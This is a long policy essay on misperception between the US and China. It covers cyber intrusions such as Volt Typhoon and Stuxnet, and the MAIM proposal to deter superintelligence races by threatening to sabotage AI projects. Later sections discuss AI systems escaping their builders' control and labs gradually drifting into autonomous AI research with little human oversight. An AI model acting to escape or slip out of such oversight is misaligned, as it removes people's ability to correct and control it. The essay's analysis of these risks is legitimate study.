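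Much of her evidence for the difference in thinking comes from psychological experiments unrelated to war. After watching animated clips, Japanese participants reported 65% more details than Americans did, and twice as many relations between the main objects and their background. When asked which two of a panda, a monkey and a banana belong together, Americans tend to choose the two animals, while Chinese and Taiwanese participants tend to choose the monkey and the banana. Other studies found that Americans more readily explain people's behavior by their character, while East Asians consider a wider range of causes.

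The last difference bears on Jervis's argument, because a threatening state that attributes a rival's weapons to the rival's character overlooks its own threat. Abbe retells one of Jervis's cases from Vietnam. During a truce in 1967, American officials took the presence of North Vietnamese forces in the south as evidence of aggressive intentions, while the United States was itself sending in more troops and supplies. The officials did not acknowledge that the other side could interpret the American reinforcements in the same way.

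Deciding whether a monkey goes with a panda or a banana is very different from the judgments a general staff makes. Abbe acknowledges that many of the studies she relies on compare Westerners with Japanese, Korean or Singaporean participants and treat East Asia as a cluster. She also cautions that people within each culture vary substantially and that cultural differences in thinking do not imply different institutions. Some of the differences also depend on the setting. When Chinese students did the panda task in English, the gap between them and Americans shrank, so a Chinese diplomat who works in English might differ less from his American counterpart than the averages suggest.

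The survey findings only partly fit her account. If East Asians adopt other points of view more easily, one might expect Chinese respondents to show less security-dilemma thinking, but Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found that they showed more. Being able to take a rival's perspective evidently does not guarantee a milder view of that rival. The more negative Chinese view of the United States might also come more from history and nearby American forces than from any habit of thought. The evidence so far that Chinese observers see more hostility is stronger than the evidence for any particular cultural explanation.

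For these reasons Abbe recommends what she calls perspective seeking, in which officials look for information about how the other side sees things, test their assumptions against it and revise their beliefs. She wants the American security establishment to invest in language training and study abroad, recruit people from bicultural backgrounds, and slow decisions down to leave time to catch errors. Few Americans speak a Chinese language, few Chinese people speak English, and travel between the countries has declined since the pandemic began in 2020, so each side has had fewer chances to learn the other's views directly.

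Abbe illustrates the effect of time with the August 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. China responded with military exercises and fired missiles that landed near Taiwan and in Japan's exclusive economic zone. Abbe thinks that a delay of some months before the visit, and the strong signals China sent in response to it, probably helped each side understand the other's motives and avoid a larger crisis. This is a plausible reading of one case, but we can't know what would have happened without the delay.

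Asking people in a rival country for their views has worked before. The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke conversational Russian, visited the Soviet Union and reported in 1961 that the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was "curiously similar to our view of them". A Chinese official who wanted to reassure Washington might learn more by surveying Americans than by trying to imagine how they think, and surveys in China could help an American official in the same way.

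None of these experiments tested whether asking a rival about its fears gives a more accurate picture than imagining them. Landau-Wells's results suggest why asking might work better, since people who did not share a fear made mistakes by relying on their own idea of it. But her worried respondents had no reason to misstate their fears, while rival governments sometimes do, so officials still have to check a rival's answers against its actions.

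## How states have read cyber intrusions and sabotage aimed at them

In the mid-2000s, Chinese hackers were stealing secrets from American networks. To learn what they would do next, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, broke into five of the computers the hackers worked from. It found copies of new hacking tools and information on future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. The agency could use all of this to protect American networks.

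Ben Buchanan, an American scholar of cyber conflict, took this account from leaked NSA documents. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), he treats the break-in as an example of hacking for defensive reasons. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), he wondered what Chinese officials would have thought if they had discovered it.

A state that breaks into another's important networks to protect its own will threaten the other state, often without meaning to. Ben Buchanan named this problem the cybersecurity dilemma and explained it in an essay of the same title. A state can build most weapons at home and send them wherever it needs them. To damage a particular network, however, it usually has to get inside beforehand, study the system and build a tool that works only there. A government that wants the option of retaliating therefore has to break in during peacetime. Other governments break in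 only to watch, as the NSA did. But the operations that wiped data at the oil company Saudi Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does, so a victim that finds an intruder cannot tell from the access alone what the intruder intends.

Buchanan expects the victim to judge an intrusion by how far it trusts the intruding state, how important the network is, and how dangerous it thinks intrusions are in general. Rivals will rarely trust each other enough for that to help.

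A government that breaks into a rival's networks can't easily explain its purpose. An army can announce an exercise and invite observers, but an intruder that says it is only watching reveals the break-in and prompts the victim to look for it. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy at the White House, said that cyber operations are very easy to defend against if you know much about them. Jervis's twelfth hypothesis doesn't strictly cover intruders, because it concerns intentions that states don't try to conceal, and intruders conceal nearly everything. But a government that hides an operation may still think its general purpose is obvious.

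### "Defend forward"

In September 2018 the US Department of Defense publicly stated its aims in the *DoD Cyber Strategy 2018 Summary*. It promised to "defend forward to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity short of armed conflict. It also promised to collect intelligence and prepare cyber capabilities for use in a crisis or war, and named China and Russia as its main concerns.

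Some Americans thought this needed little explanation. According to a commentary in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, the idea "should surprise nobody" because the department already operated outside the country's borders in every other domain.

Lyu Jinghua, a former colonel in the Chinese army, was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Lyu (2018), in *A Chinese Perspective on the Pentagon’s Cyber Strategy*, compared the Pentagon's new cyber strategy with its predecessors. In 2011 the Pentagon had spoken of "active cyber defense", which meant stopping intrusions into its own networks. It now planned to act at the source of intrusions, which would often be in another country. The new strategy dropped phrases about mitigating risks and controlling escalation, and it put "building a more lethal joint force" first in its approach. China, which was fourth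 among the security challenges in an American military strategy of 2015, now came first. Lyu concluded that other countries would feel less secure and respond in kind, which she called a security dilemma.

Robert Chesney, an American law professor, agreed that the doctrine might raise the risk of escalation. But in *An American Perspective on a Chinese Perspective*, Chesney (2018) complained that Lyu had left out the reasons for it, including Russia's hacking during the 2016 election, Iran's attacks on American banks and North Korea's attack on Sony. He also said she had passed over China's theft of American intellectual property. He thought the United States was unusually exposed to hacking and was reacting to what others were already doing. He wrote that focusing on China missed the immediate justification, which was the conduct of the other three countries. A Chinese reader had some reason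 to doubt that, since the department itself had put China at the top of its list.

Buchanan and Williams (2018) wrote in *A Deepening U.S.-China Cybersecurity Dilemma* that defending forward can look a lot like attacking forward to its target, but that Lyu had largely ignored the threat Americans saw from China. She had contrasted an American preference for striking first with China's promise to attack only after being attacked. Buchanan and Williams replied that China's 2015 defence white paper combined strategic defence with "operational and tactical offense". They expected American policymakers to find her distinction meaningless, and Chinese policymakers to overlook the limits that Americans believed they were observing. Britain and Germany had each overlooked such limits in the other's bombing in 1940.

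Lyu asked Americans to consider how their doctrine looked from China, but she offered China's stated principles as a fair guide to its conduct. Chesney and his colleagues had no more reason to accept that than a German official had to accept Crowe's assurance that England sought no quarrels.

In her reply, *What Really Matters in 'Defending Forward'?* (2018), Lyu said she did not think any country was innocent, and that escalation came from each believing it was only defending itself. She asked the Americans what kinds of attack would trigger defending forward, whether the United States would give notice before going after a private hacker on another country's territory, and whether its programmers could mark a tool to show if it was for spying or for attack. She was asking for the assurance that Schelling thought every deterrent threat needs.

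A later article in Lawfare, the American site that carried the whole exchange, criticised Chinese commentators for failing to grasp persistent engagement, the theory behind the doctrine. Under this theory, American operators contest their rivals continuously instead of waiting for a provocation, so Lyu's question about triggers rested on a misunderstanding. If that is right, a specialist who had read the documents closely and lived in the United States still misread the policy, which supports Jervis. But the correct reading is hardly more comforting than hers, because a target cannot avoid American operations by refraining from provocation.

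It is hard to tell how much real fear lies behind Chinese criticism. Lyu was writing in English to persuade Americans to show restraint. Chinese officials had also objected to the milder strategy of 2015. According to Defense One's *Here’s a Chinese Take on the Pentagon's New Cyber Strategy* (2015), a defence ministry spokesman warned of an arms race and told the United States to stop "seeking absolute security for itself". If Chinese officials condemn both mild and bold strategies, their condemnation is weak evidence of how threatening they find either one. According to Persuasion's *Hacked in China*, another commentator, An Ping, called the "Hunt Forward" operations a ruse for attacking and stealing. In these operations, American teams look for intruders on the networks of partner governments that have invited them.

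American officials did not change course. The Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) reported that they had carried out a "significant number" of operations under the policy since 2018, and described these as protecting the homeland.

Lyu proposed agreed limits instead, but each side has treated the other's interest in rules as a tactic. Buchanan and Williams pointed out that China had helped bring down a round of United Nations talks on cyber norms in 2017. Chinese officers were also suspicious. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, quotes the retired general Hao Yeli describing the making of rules for cyberspace as great powers "playing a chess game of interests".

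### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva meeting

Security researchers gave the name Volt Typhoon to a Chinese hacking campaign inside American ports, water utilities, airports and other infrastructure. American intelligence officials linked it to China's military and concluded that it was meant to allow swift, destructive attacks in a future conflict, according to The Tribune's *China privately admitted to US infrastructure cyberattacks*. A water utility holds few secrets worth stealing, so spying is a less natural explanation there than in a government ministry. In public, Chinese officials blamed a criminal group or accused the Americans of exaggerating.

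In December 2024, officials of the outgoing Biden administration met a Chinese delegation in Geneva. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the following April, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese side had linked the intrusions into U.S. infrastructure to growing American support for Taiwan. The *Journal* called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. Most of the Americans in the room still took them as a tacit admission, and a former official described them as a warning about Taiwan. The remarks startled the American officials because they were used to denials, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*.

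Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, thought the message was deliberate. He told the *Journal* that a Chinese official would probably acknowledge such intrusions only on instructions from the top of Xi Jinping's government, as WLS-AM (2025), a Chicago radio station, reported. That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the official meant to acknowledge them. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* later made the story firmer, reporting that the Chinese side had "confirmed" the attacks. There is no public Chinese account of the meeting to compare with the American one.

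Chinese leaders may have meant the campaign defensively. If they regard Taiwan as part of China, they could see the ability to disrupt American ports as a way to keep the United States out of a war there. The Pentagon had announced in 2018 that it would prepare cyber capabilities for use in a crisis, and Buchanan and Williams had little doubt that American agencies hack Chinese targets for more than defensive reasons. American officials who call their own preparations a contingency plan and China's a prelude to attack may be right about both, but they are relying on knowledge of their own intentions that Chinese officials do not have.

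China could also use a threat over Taiwan to demand more than restraint. According to *Understanding Weishe* (2025), a study of Chinese military texts, the Chinese word usually translated as "deterrence" also covers compellence and coercion. In Schelling's terms, warning the United States not to enter a war over Taiwan would be deterrence, while demanding that it reduce its existing support would be compellence. None of the press accounts mentions a Chinese offer to leave American networks if the United States complied. Joel Wuthnow, an American analyst of China's military, argues in *Taming the Hegemon* that Chinese deterrent signals in the nuclear, space and cyber fields could make a crisis less stable even if they are meant to avoid escalation.

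There is little public sign that the Geneva remarks made Washington more cautious, if that was their purpose. In a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the critic wrote that senior officials of the next administration repeatedly stressed the need to hit back at foreign hackers while cutting the budget and staff of the agency that helps protect civilian networks. But those officials were not in the administration that heard the remarks, and they may have preferred offence anyway.

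### China's accusation of 2025

In October 2025 China's main civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, made a similar charge against the United States. It accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time. According to Fortune (2025), the ministry said that in 2022 the NSA had exploited flaws in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal information from staff members' devices, and had later used 42 kinds of "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's internal networks.

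After describing the access, the ministry listed what an attack on the centre could cause, including power cuts, paralysed transport, financial disruption and failed space launches. The state-run *China Daily* carried the list in *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025), a headline that treated the sabotage as an American plan. American officials had reasoned similarly about the water utilities. Each government found the other inside a system that society depends on and inferred that the intruder wanted to be able to break it.

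The inference may be right in both cases, in one, or in neither. The NSA might have wanted the centre's data, a way into other networks, or the ability to disturb the clocks in wartime. The ministry waited until 2025 to publicise intrusions that it dated back to 2022, by which time Americans had been complaining about Volt Typhoon for more than a year. The charge allowed Chinese officials to present their country as a victim, whether or not the intrusions had frightened them.

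### Stuxnet and Iran's response

The nearest precedent for sabotaging a rival's AI project is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The United States and Israel began the operation in 2007, according to a chronology by Anderson and Sadjadpour, analysts of Iran's cyber activity. The two states were trying to slow a nuclear programme that they thought would make a rival more dangerous later. The operation became public in 2010.

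Stuxnet was damaging, but it was a poor signal. The saboteurs wanted to go unnoticed, so they could not announce a limit for Iran to respect or promise to stop if it did. When Iranian officials finally understood what had happened, they learned that their enemies were willing to wreck the programme, but not what Iran could do, short of giving it up, to end the sabotage.

Iran answered two years later, in 2012, when hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, in waves that lasted into the following year. According to a 2013 NSA document prepared for a meeting with the agency's British counterpart and published by The Intercept (2015), the NSA had learned from intercepted communications that the attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. IBTimes UK's *Edward Snowden documents* reports that the agency also knew senior Iranian officials were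 aware of the attacks, and that it expected more. New American sanctions may also have contributed, since the bank attacks followed them, as Axios' *Iran's history of hacking and being hacked* (2019) points out.

Iran may also have learned from its enemies' attacks. In April 2012 malware struck its oil industry, and in August other malware destroyed data at Saudi Aramco, the oil company of Iran's regional rival. The NSA wrote that Iran, itself the victim of a similar attack, had shown an ability to learn from it.

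The document counts against the simplest version of Jervis's claim, because the NSA traced Iran's attacks to what the United States and its allies had done rather than to sheer aggressiveness. But the agency reached this view after the attacks, and the document does not show whether the officials who approved Stuxnet had expected them.

Few other Americans could have reached the same view in 2012, because the government had not acknowledged the sabotage. To a bank or its customers, the attacks looked unprovoked. In 2018 Chesney still listed them among the reasons for defending forward without mentioning Stuxnet, and Lyu added Stuxnet to the list in her reply. Secrecy had kept the American public from seeing why Iran was angry, which matters because public opinion helps decide how harshly the US government responds.

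The same document records that Iranian officials had found more American tools in their networks in 2012. TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015) describes these as evidence that the United States was preparing "computer surveillance or cyberattacks". Even with a secret American memorandum, the reporters could not say which. The Iranians did not have the memorandum and had already been attacked with Stuxnet, so they had good reason to assume the tools were for cyberattacks.

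### Iranian strikes on data centres

In 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran openly attacked data centres. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed the damage (Fortune, 2026), and banks and other businesses in the region lost services.

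Iran's Fars news agency said that the Revolutionary Guards deliberately hit the AWS data centers because they supported American military and intelligence operations, according to TechRadar's *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate*. The technology site heise online cautioned that nobody could verify this, and that Iran might have been justifying accidental hits after the fact. About a week later, an American-Israeli missile struck the digital security centre of Sepah Bank in Tehran because of the bank's alleged ties to Iran's military, according to the Asia Society. Both sides gave the same sort of reason for hitting a civilian company's computers.

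In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles, in retaliation for American bombing of a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. Amazon's public status page did not confirm the claim, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), and it-daily's *Renewed Attack* found no confirmation from Bahrain or Western media.

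Analysts interviewed for *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) saw the March strikes as a sign of a new kind of war in which AI plays a growing strategic part. The strikes show that a state at war will hit data centres, or at least claim credit for hitting them. They are a weaker precedent for threatening to sabotage an AI project in peacetime, because Iran was already fighting the country whose company owned the buildings and did not say it was trying to stop anyone from building more capable AI.

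### Secret access as a deterrent

A government that wants to use its hidden access to a rival's networks as a deterrent has to reveal enough for the rival to notice the threat, but not so much that the rival can find the access and close it. The Chinese hints in Geneva came after the Americans had found Volt Typhoon, when China had less to lose by speaking.

Many intrusions go unnoticed for a long time, which also makes the target's silence hard to interpret. Lyu cited 2017 figures from the security firm FireEye, which put the median time before a victim detected an intruder at 75.5 days in the Americas and 498 days in the Asia-Pacific region. She suggested that countries with weaker detection may seem calm only because they do not know that anyone has broken in, and so have been neither frightened nor deterred.

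Hidden access also tends to decay, as Rebecca Slayton pointed out in a review symposium on Buchanan's book (Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018), *Roundtable 10-6*). The longer an intruder waits, the more likely the target is to discover the intrusion, or to change its systems in a way that happens to make the tool useless. A state that relies on such access therefore has a reason to use it early, perhaps before the rival has done what the threat forbids. A target that understands this will be less likely to trust a promise that holding back will keep it safe.

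Jon Lindsay, a political scientist in the same symposium, doubted that any of this leads to war. States that discovered damaging intrusions had done nothing, imposed sanctions, or retaliated covertly and with restraint. In war games run by the researcher Jacquelyn Schneider, American officials and officers avoided cyber attacks early in a crisis because the attacks seemed too provocative, and later because they seemed less effective than ordinary weapons. Lindsay added that discovering an intrusion can make a target back down, if the target learns from it that the intruder would win a war or cares more about the dispute. During the Cold War, he wrote, each side learned from the other's spying what the other cared about and where it would resist.

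The cases since 2018 mostly fit his view. Americans and Chinese have read each other's intrusions as preparation for attack, and neither government has publicly gone beyond accusations, sanctions and more hacking. The fear that Buchanan predicted has appeared more reliably than the escalation. But this restraint does not prove that the hidden access deterred anyone. If China never uses its access to American ports, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it was holding that access in reserve, was held back by American threats, or never intended to attack. The documents that could settle this are secret, and officials on both sides discuss intrusions mainly when it suits them.

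Lindsay also gave a reason why victims may not panic. Spying and sabotage often depend on the same access, and a failed act of sabotage exposes it, so an intruder usually gains more by continuing to spy. A victim that knows this can reasonably treat most intrusions as spying. That would be harder if the intruding state had already threatened, as MAIM's proponents recommend, to sabotage the project it broke into. Even an intruder that came only to check whether its rival was keeping its promises would then look like a saboteur.

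## What Western proposals to sabotage AI projects assume about China

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the great powers could keep one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to it. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang came from Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI. All three are Americans, but they were not speaking for the American government.

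These proposals start from what superintelligence might do to nuclear deterrence. A state that had it alone might find all its rivals' hidden submarines, or build defences that stop their missiles, and then dictate terms to them. A state that built it and lost control of it would endanger everyone, including itself. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whatever its builders intend. They also have the means, because the most advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide. A government that understands this should expect rivals to disable its project before it succeeds, and so should not attempt it.

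The sabotage would begin with spies finding out what a project was doing. Hackers or insiders might then quietly corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, so that the model turned out worse than its makers expected. An open cyberattack might knock out a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes on the buildings are among the most severe options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an article on why states should not race, notes that the proposal treats them as a last resort.

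Hendrycks and his co-authors add measures to keep sabotage from escalating into war. They propose that governments tell each other in advance which steps they might take and in what order, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. Governments should also build large data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people, and let rivals inspect their projects, perhaps using AI systems that examine the code and report only whether it complies with a rule. Inspection would help states leave ordinary commercial projects alone.

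*Superintelligence Strategy* does not assume that a rival would automatically understand the threat. Its table of policy problems lists preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical task, but defining escalation thresholds and signalling intent as "wicked" problems, which have no clear solution and tend to produce new difficulties when someone tries to solve them.

### From sabotage to the threat of sabotage

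The central sentence of the proposal changed within weeks. When Hendrycks announced the paper in the forum post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), about artificial superintelligence, states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", according to the summary he reproduced. In the version dated 14 April 2025, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence".

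The April wording describes a threat, which gives the target a chance to avoid the attack, unlike the preventive attack in the March wording. It also covers "destabilizing" projects, a smaller group than the "competing" projects covered in March. Every serious Chinese AI project competes with American ones, so under the March wording a Chinese company might have invited sabotage just by doing well.

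The old meaning survives elsewhere. In the abstract of the April version, rivals still answer a bid for dominance with "preventive sabotage". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary for general readers in the AI Safety Newsletter, the Center for AI Safety wrote that rivals would likely "threaten or employ preventive sabotage". Its advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, describes "the threat of preventive sabotage". A Chinese official who read all three would find an attack in the first, a threat or an attack in the second, and a threat in the third. The writers presumably knew which they meant, and this looks like a small example of Jervis's sixth hypothesis, on planners who overrate how clear their message is.

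In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They explained that nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation, whereas MAIM works by preemption, and compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This again blurred the distinction between preemption and prevention. By the usual definitions, those efforts were preventive, since Iran was not about to attack.

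The comparison with Iran helps to show that a powerful state will carry out such a threat, but it offers little evidence that the state will hold off if the target complies. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018, although international inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran then went far past the limits, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed its enrichment plants. An American official could describe these events as Iranian defiance, but a Chinese official deciding whether restraint would protect his country's laboratories might focus on the American withdrawal.

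Iran is also an example of one-sided sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible regimes for AI, suggests that a world of mutual sabotage threats may be the default. Its other precedents, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic work and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme, were one-sided too. None of these cases shows how two powers behave when each knows that the other can sabotage it.

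### Whether the threat would be carried out

For a US threat of sabotage to restrain China without frightening it into racing harder, Chinese leaders would have to believe that sabotage will follow if they try to build superintelligence and won't if they don't. They would also have to know what counts as trying and expect the United States to keep to the same limit. The proposal's defenders have argued hardest for the claim that sabotage will follow an attempt.

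Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI depends on hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it, because that is already their job.

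*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by the critic Peter Wildeford, considers the same situation, in which a country learns that its rival is close to superintelligence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney doubt that governments would see the danger in time and think sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation. A reader of Hendrycks's post objected that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that the United States and other countries have dozens of large data-centre sites run by different companies.

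If these critics are right, Chinese leaders might discount the threat and carry on, without being alarmed by it. The threat would then fail in the way the deterrence model describes.

Better defences could make the threat more frightening, however. *Against racing to AGI* considers what would happen if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other hidden interference. Governments could then threaten only missile strikes, a situation it calls "dangerously unstable". A government that had started by hinting at corrupted training runs would now be threatening to bomb its rival, without ever deciding to make its policy harsher. Its officials might still think of the policy as mild.

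### Whether restraint would bring safety

The proposal's defenders offer much less argument for the promise that China would be safe if it showed restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They are surely right, and they use the point to explain why states will resort to sabotage. But a MAIM threat also includes an American promise, and they don't explain why a government that dismissed the first promise should believe the second.

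Supporters of these proposals could argue that China has reason to believe a promise not to sabotage its projects, because sabotage is risky and a state that felt safe would gain little from it. China can also watch whether the promise is kept, and Schelling thought that each year without an attack makes a deterrent threat more reassuring. But sabotage may be invisible. Training runs often disappoint for ordinary reasons, so if a Chinese model turned out badly, its makers might not be able to tell their own mistake from American interference, and their security service would be inclined to suspect interference. China might never be reassured, even if the Americans did nothing.

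Wildeford and Delaney object that victims may be unable to tell who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't need attribution, since the risk of sabotage by anyone can discourage a project. That is a good answer about deterrence, but assurance does need attribution. A government that held back and suffered sabotage anyway would have to work out whether the United States had broken its word or someone else had acted. The United States can't promise that other states will show restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals.

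An invented example shows how much this matters. Say China values a successful dash for superintelligence at 100 and holding back in safety at 0, and that sabotage would cost it 30 in ruined equipment and lost business. If it thinks sabotage would stop the dash with probability p, the dash is worth

100 × (1 − p) − 30 × p = 100 − 130p.

China should hold back if sabotage has more than about a 77% chance of working. If China expects to suffer the same sabotage half the time even when it holds back, holding back is worth −15, and the chance has to exceed 88%. If it expects sabotage whatever it does, holding back is worth −30, and the threat gives it a reason to stop only if sabotage is certain to work.

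Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, who argue that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, since the programme is gone either way. In the same example, this means setting the extra loss from sabotage at 0 instead of 30. Even a government that fully believed the American promise would then have reason to continue its programme, unless it thought sabotage was certain to succeed.

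A different change to the numbers favours MAIM. If Chinese leaders thought that a superintelligence had a 40% chance of escaping their control, and that this would be as bad as success would be good, the dash would be worth only 20 even without the risk of sabotage. A chance of sabotage above 40% would then be enough to deter it. A government that already fears what it is building is much easier to deter, so talks about the danger of losing control might do more for stability than better means of sabotage.

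### Whether the forbidden work is recognisable

Hendrycks and Khoja say what a state should not do. The clearest case is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors, with little or no human oversight. They distinguish this from research in which AI assists people.

The definition is clear, but a laboratory could cross the line gradually. Its engineers might at first check every change the AI proposed, then only a sample, and later approve whole batches without reading them. Each step would seem to them like ordinary efficiency. An outside observer would see the same machines drawing the same power throughout.

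Several critics question whether a state could detect a rival's AI progress in time. David Abecassis argues that recursive self-improvement could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Jason Ross Arnold says that a rival's progress is hard to observe and that sudden advances catch states off guard. A reader of Hendrycks's post asked how an outsider could know whether a computing cluster hidden in a mine was still catching up with existing chatbots or already making discoveries beyond human reach.

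Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months or years, which would leave time to react. They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race for that and see inspection as the remedy. They also deny that a deterrent needs a precise line. Laws work with vague words such as "reasonable", and American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive. No rival seems eager to test that threshold.

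This shows that a vague threat can deter, but the power grid is a poor guide to AI. A state that wants to stay well clear of the American line can leave the grid alone and lose little. No major power intends to leave AI alone, and Hendrycks and his co-authors advise states to compete in it. Chinese officials would therefore need to know how far they could go. The vaguer the line, the more of their ordinary research they would have to treat as a possible target.

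Hendrycks and Khoja hope that continuing talks would make the line clearer over time. If all else failed, they write, the rival would learn from a mild early act of sabotage that it had crossed a line. Stuxnet is a discouraging precedent, since Iran could not tell from the damage where it could safely have stopped.

### Whether the United States would accept the same limit

The proposal is least developed on whether the United States would hold itself to the rule. Parts of it suggest that it would. Hendrycks opposes an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, partly because rivals would sabotage it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, interprets the scheme as mutual. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes a scheme that includes limiting AI development at home and using the threat of sabotage to make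 rivals do the same.

A Chinese reader would also notice the strategy's third part, competitiveness, which recommends adopting AI weapons and manufacturing AI chips at home. The strategy expresses the hope that "the broader Western world remains at the forefront". The CAIS Action Fund urges policymakers to put it into action "to ensure U.S. leadership", among other aims. A country can, without contradiction, seek to lead in ordinary AI and rule out a dash for superintelligence. But somebody has to judge when leadership has turned into a bid for dominance, and the United States would be judging its own case.

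Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly want to keep advanced chips from terrorists and small hostile states. In his post, Hendrycks called denying chips to powerful states worth considering, but said it was not the paper's focus. But China has faced American restrictions on advanced chips since 2022, so a plan to track chips and enforce export controls more strictly could easily seem aimed at China.

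The companies that come closest to openly planning the forbidden recursion are American. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for one, and they quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI as evidence. Chinese officials could accept every premise of the essay and conclude that enforcement should begin with companies in California. Hendrycks and Khoja cannot commit the US government to stopping these companies.

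MAIM's defenders say it does not require China to trust American goodwill, because China could sabotage an American project too. This argument depends on China keeping that ability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability needs "sufficient visibility and sabotage capability" on each side. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this up to a point. They advise laboratories to concentrate on keeping out terrorists and insiders, and consider security against a superpower enormously difficult and arguably much less important.

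A public decision to leave American laboratories open to Chinese sabotage would be a strong costly signal, since a government planning to dash ahead in AI would be unlikely to make it. But a president probably wouldn't announce such a decision. The laboratories are now exposed mostly through neglect, from which China can infer little about American aims.

An older proposal handles this problem better, though its language is more alarming. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt the training of the most powerful AI, and said its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The states making this threat would already have stopped their own programmes, so the target would have evidence that they accepted the limit. A reader of Hendrycks's post complained that Yudkowsky had not explained how to reach such an agreement and had no escalation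 ladder. Hendrycks and his co-authors provide an escalation ladder, but MAIM in its minimal form needs no treaty, so nothing would bind the states that make the threats.

### The case that states will do it anyway

Hendrycks and Khoja think that many of their critics are really objecting to the race for superintelligence. For example, Rehman and his colleagues warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but reply that this danger exists whether or not anyone proposes MAIM. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained the power to disarm it, and that governments that never discussed sabotage would still prepare for it and might use it in a panic. Discussing it in advance, they say, would let governments agree on the order of steps, learn what alarms one another and build up inspection.

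This is a good argument, and Jervis's work supports part of it. A government that believed its intentions were obvious would see no need for an escalation ladder or for talks about thresholds, so anyone who recommends them knows that rivals can misread each other. *Against racing to AGI* adds, in MAIM's favour, that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas each side in a race tries to slow the other while going faster itself.

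Under MAIM, the United States could also truthfully tell China that it would object even if it trusted China completely, because superintelligence might escape the control of whoever builds it. Few threateners in the past could have truthfully said something similar to their rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a state's own allies would be gravely concerned if it began a recursion. This argument is a promising way to avoid a spiral because it doesn't accuse the target of aggression. Defenders of MAIM might do well to put it ahead of the argument that a rival's project is a bid for "complete power".

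The problem with the claim that states will sabotage rivals' AI projects anyway is that the people who predict sabotage also recommend preparing for it. Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they advocate attacks. But one reader, who called his post a great effort to explain the danger to the American government, was unhappy that the paper kept presenting things its authors wanted as inevitable, and thought it tried too hard to become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A rival that finds new American tools for disabling data centres can't tell whether the people who built them were responding to an inevitable conflict or helping to bring it about.

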